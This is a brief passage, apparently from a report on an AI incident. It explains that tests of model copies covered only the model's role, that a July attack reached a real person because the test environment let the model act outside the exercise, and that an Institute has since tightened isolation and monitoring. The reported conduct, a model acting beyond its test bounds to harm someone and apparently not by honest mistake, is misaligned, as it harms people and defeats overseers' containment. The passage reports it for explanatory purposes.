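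The copies tested only the model's part in the incident, not the test environment's. The attack in July could reach a real person only because the environment let the model act outside the exercise. The Institute has since been isolating and monitoring its tests more strictly, which would have been worth doing even if the model had made an honest mistake.
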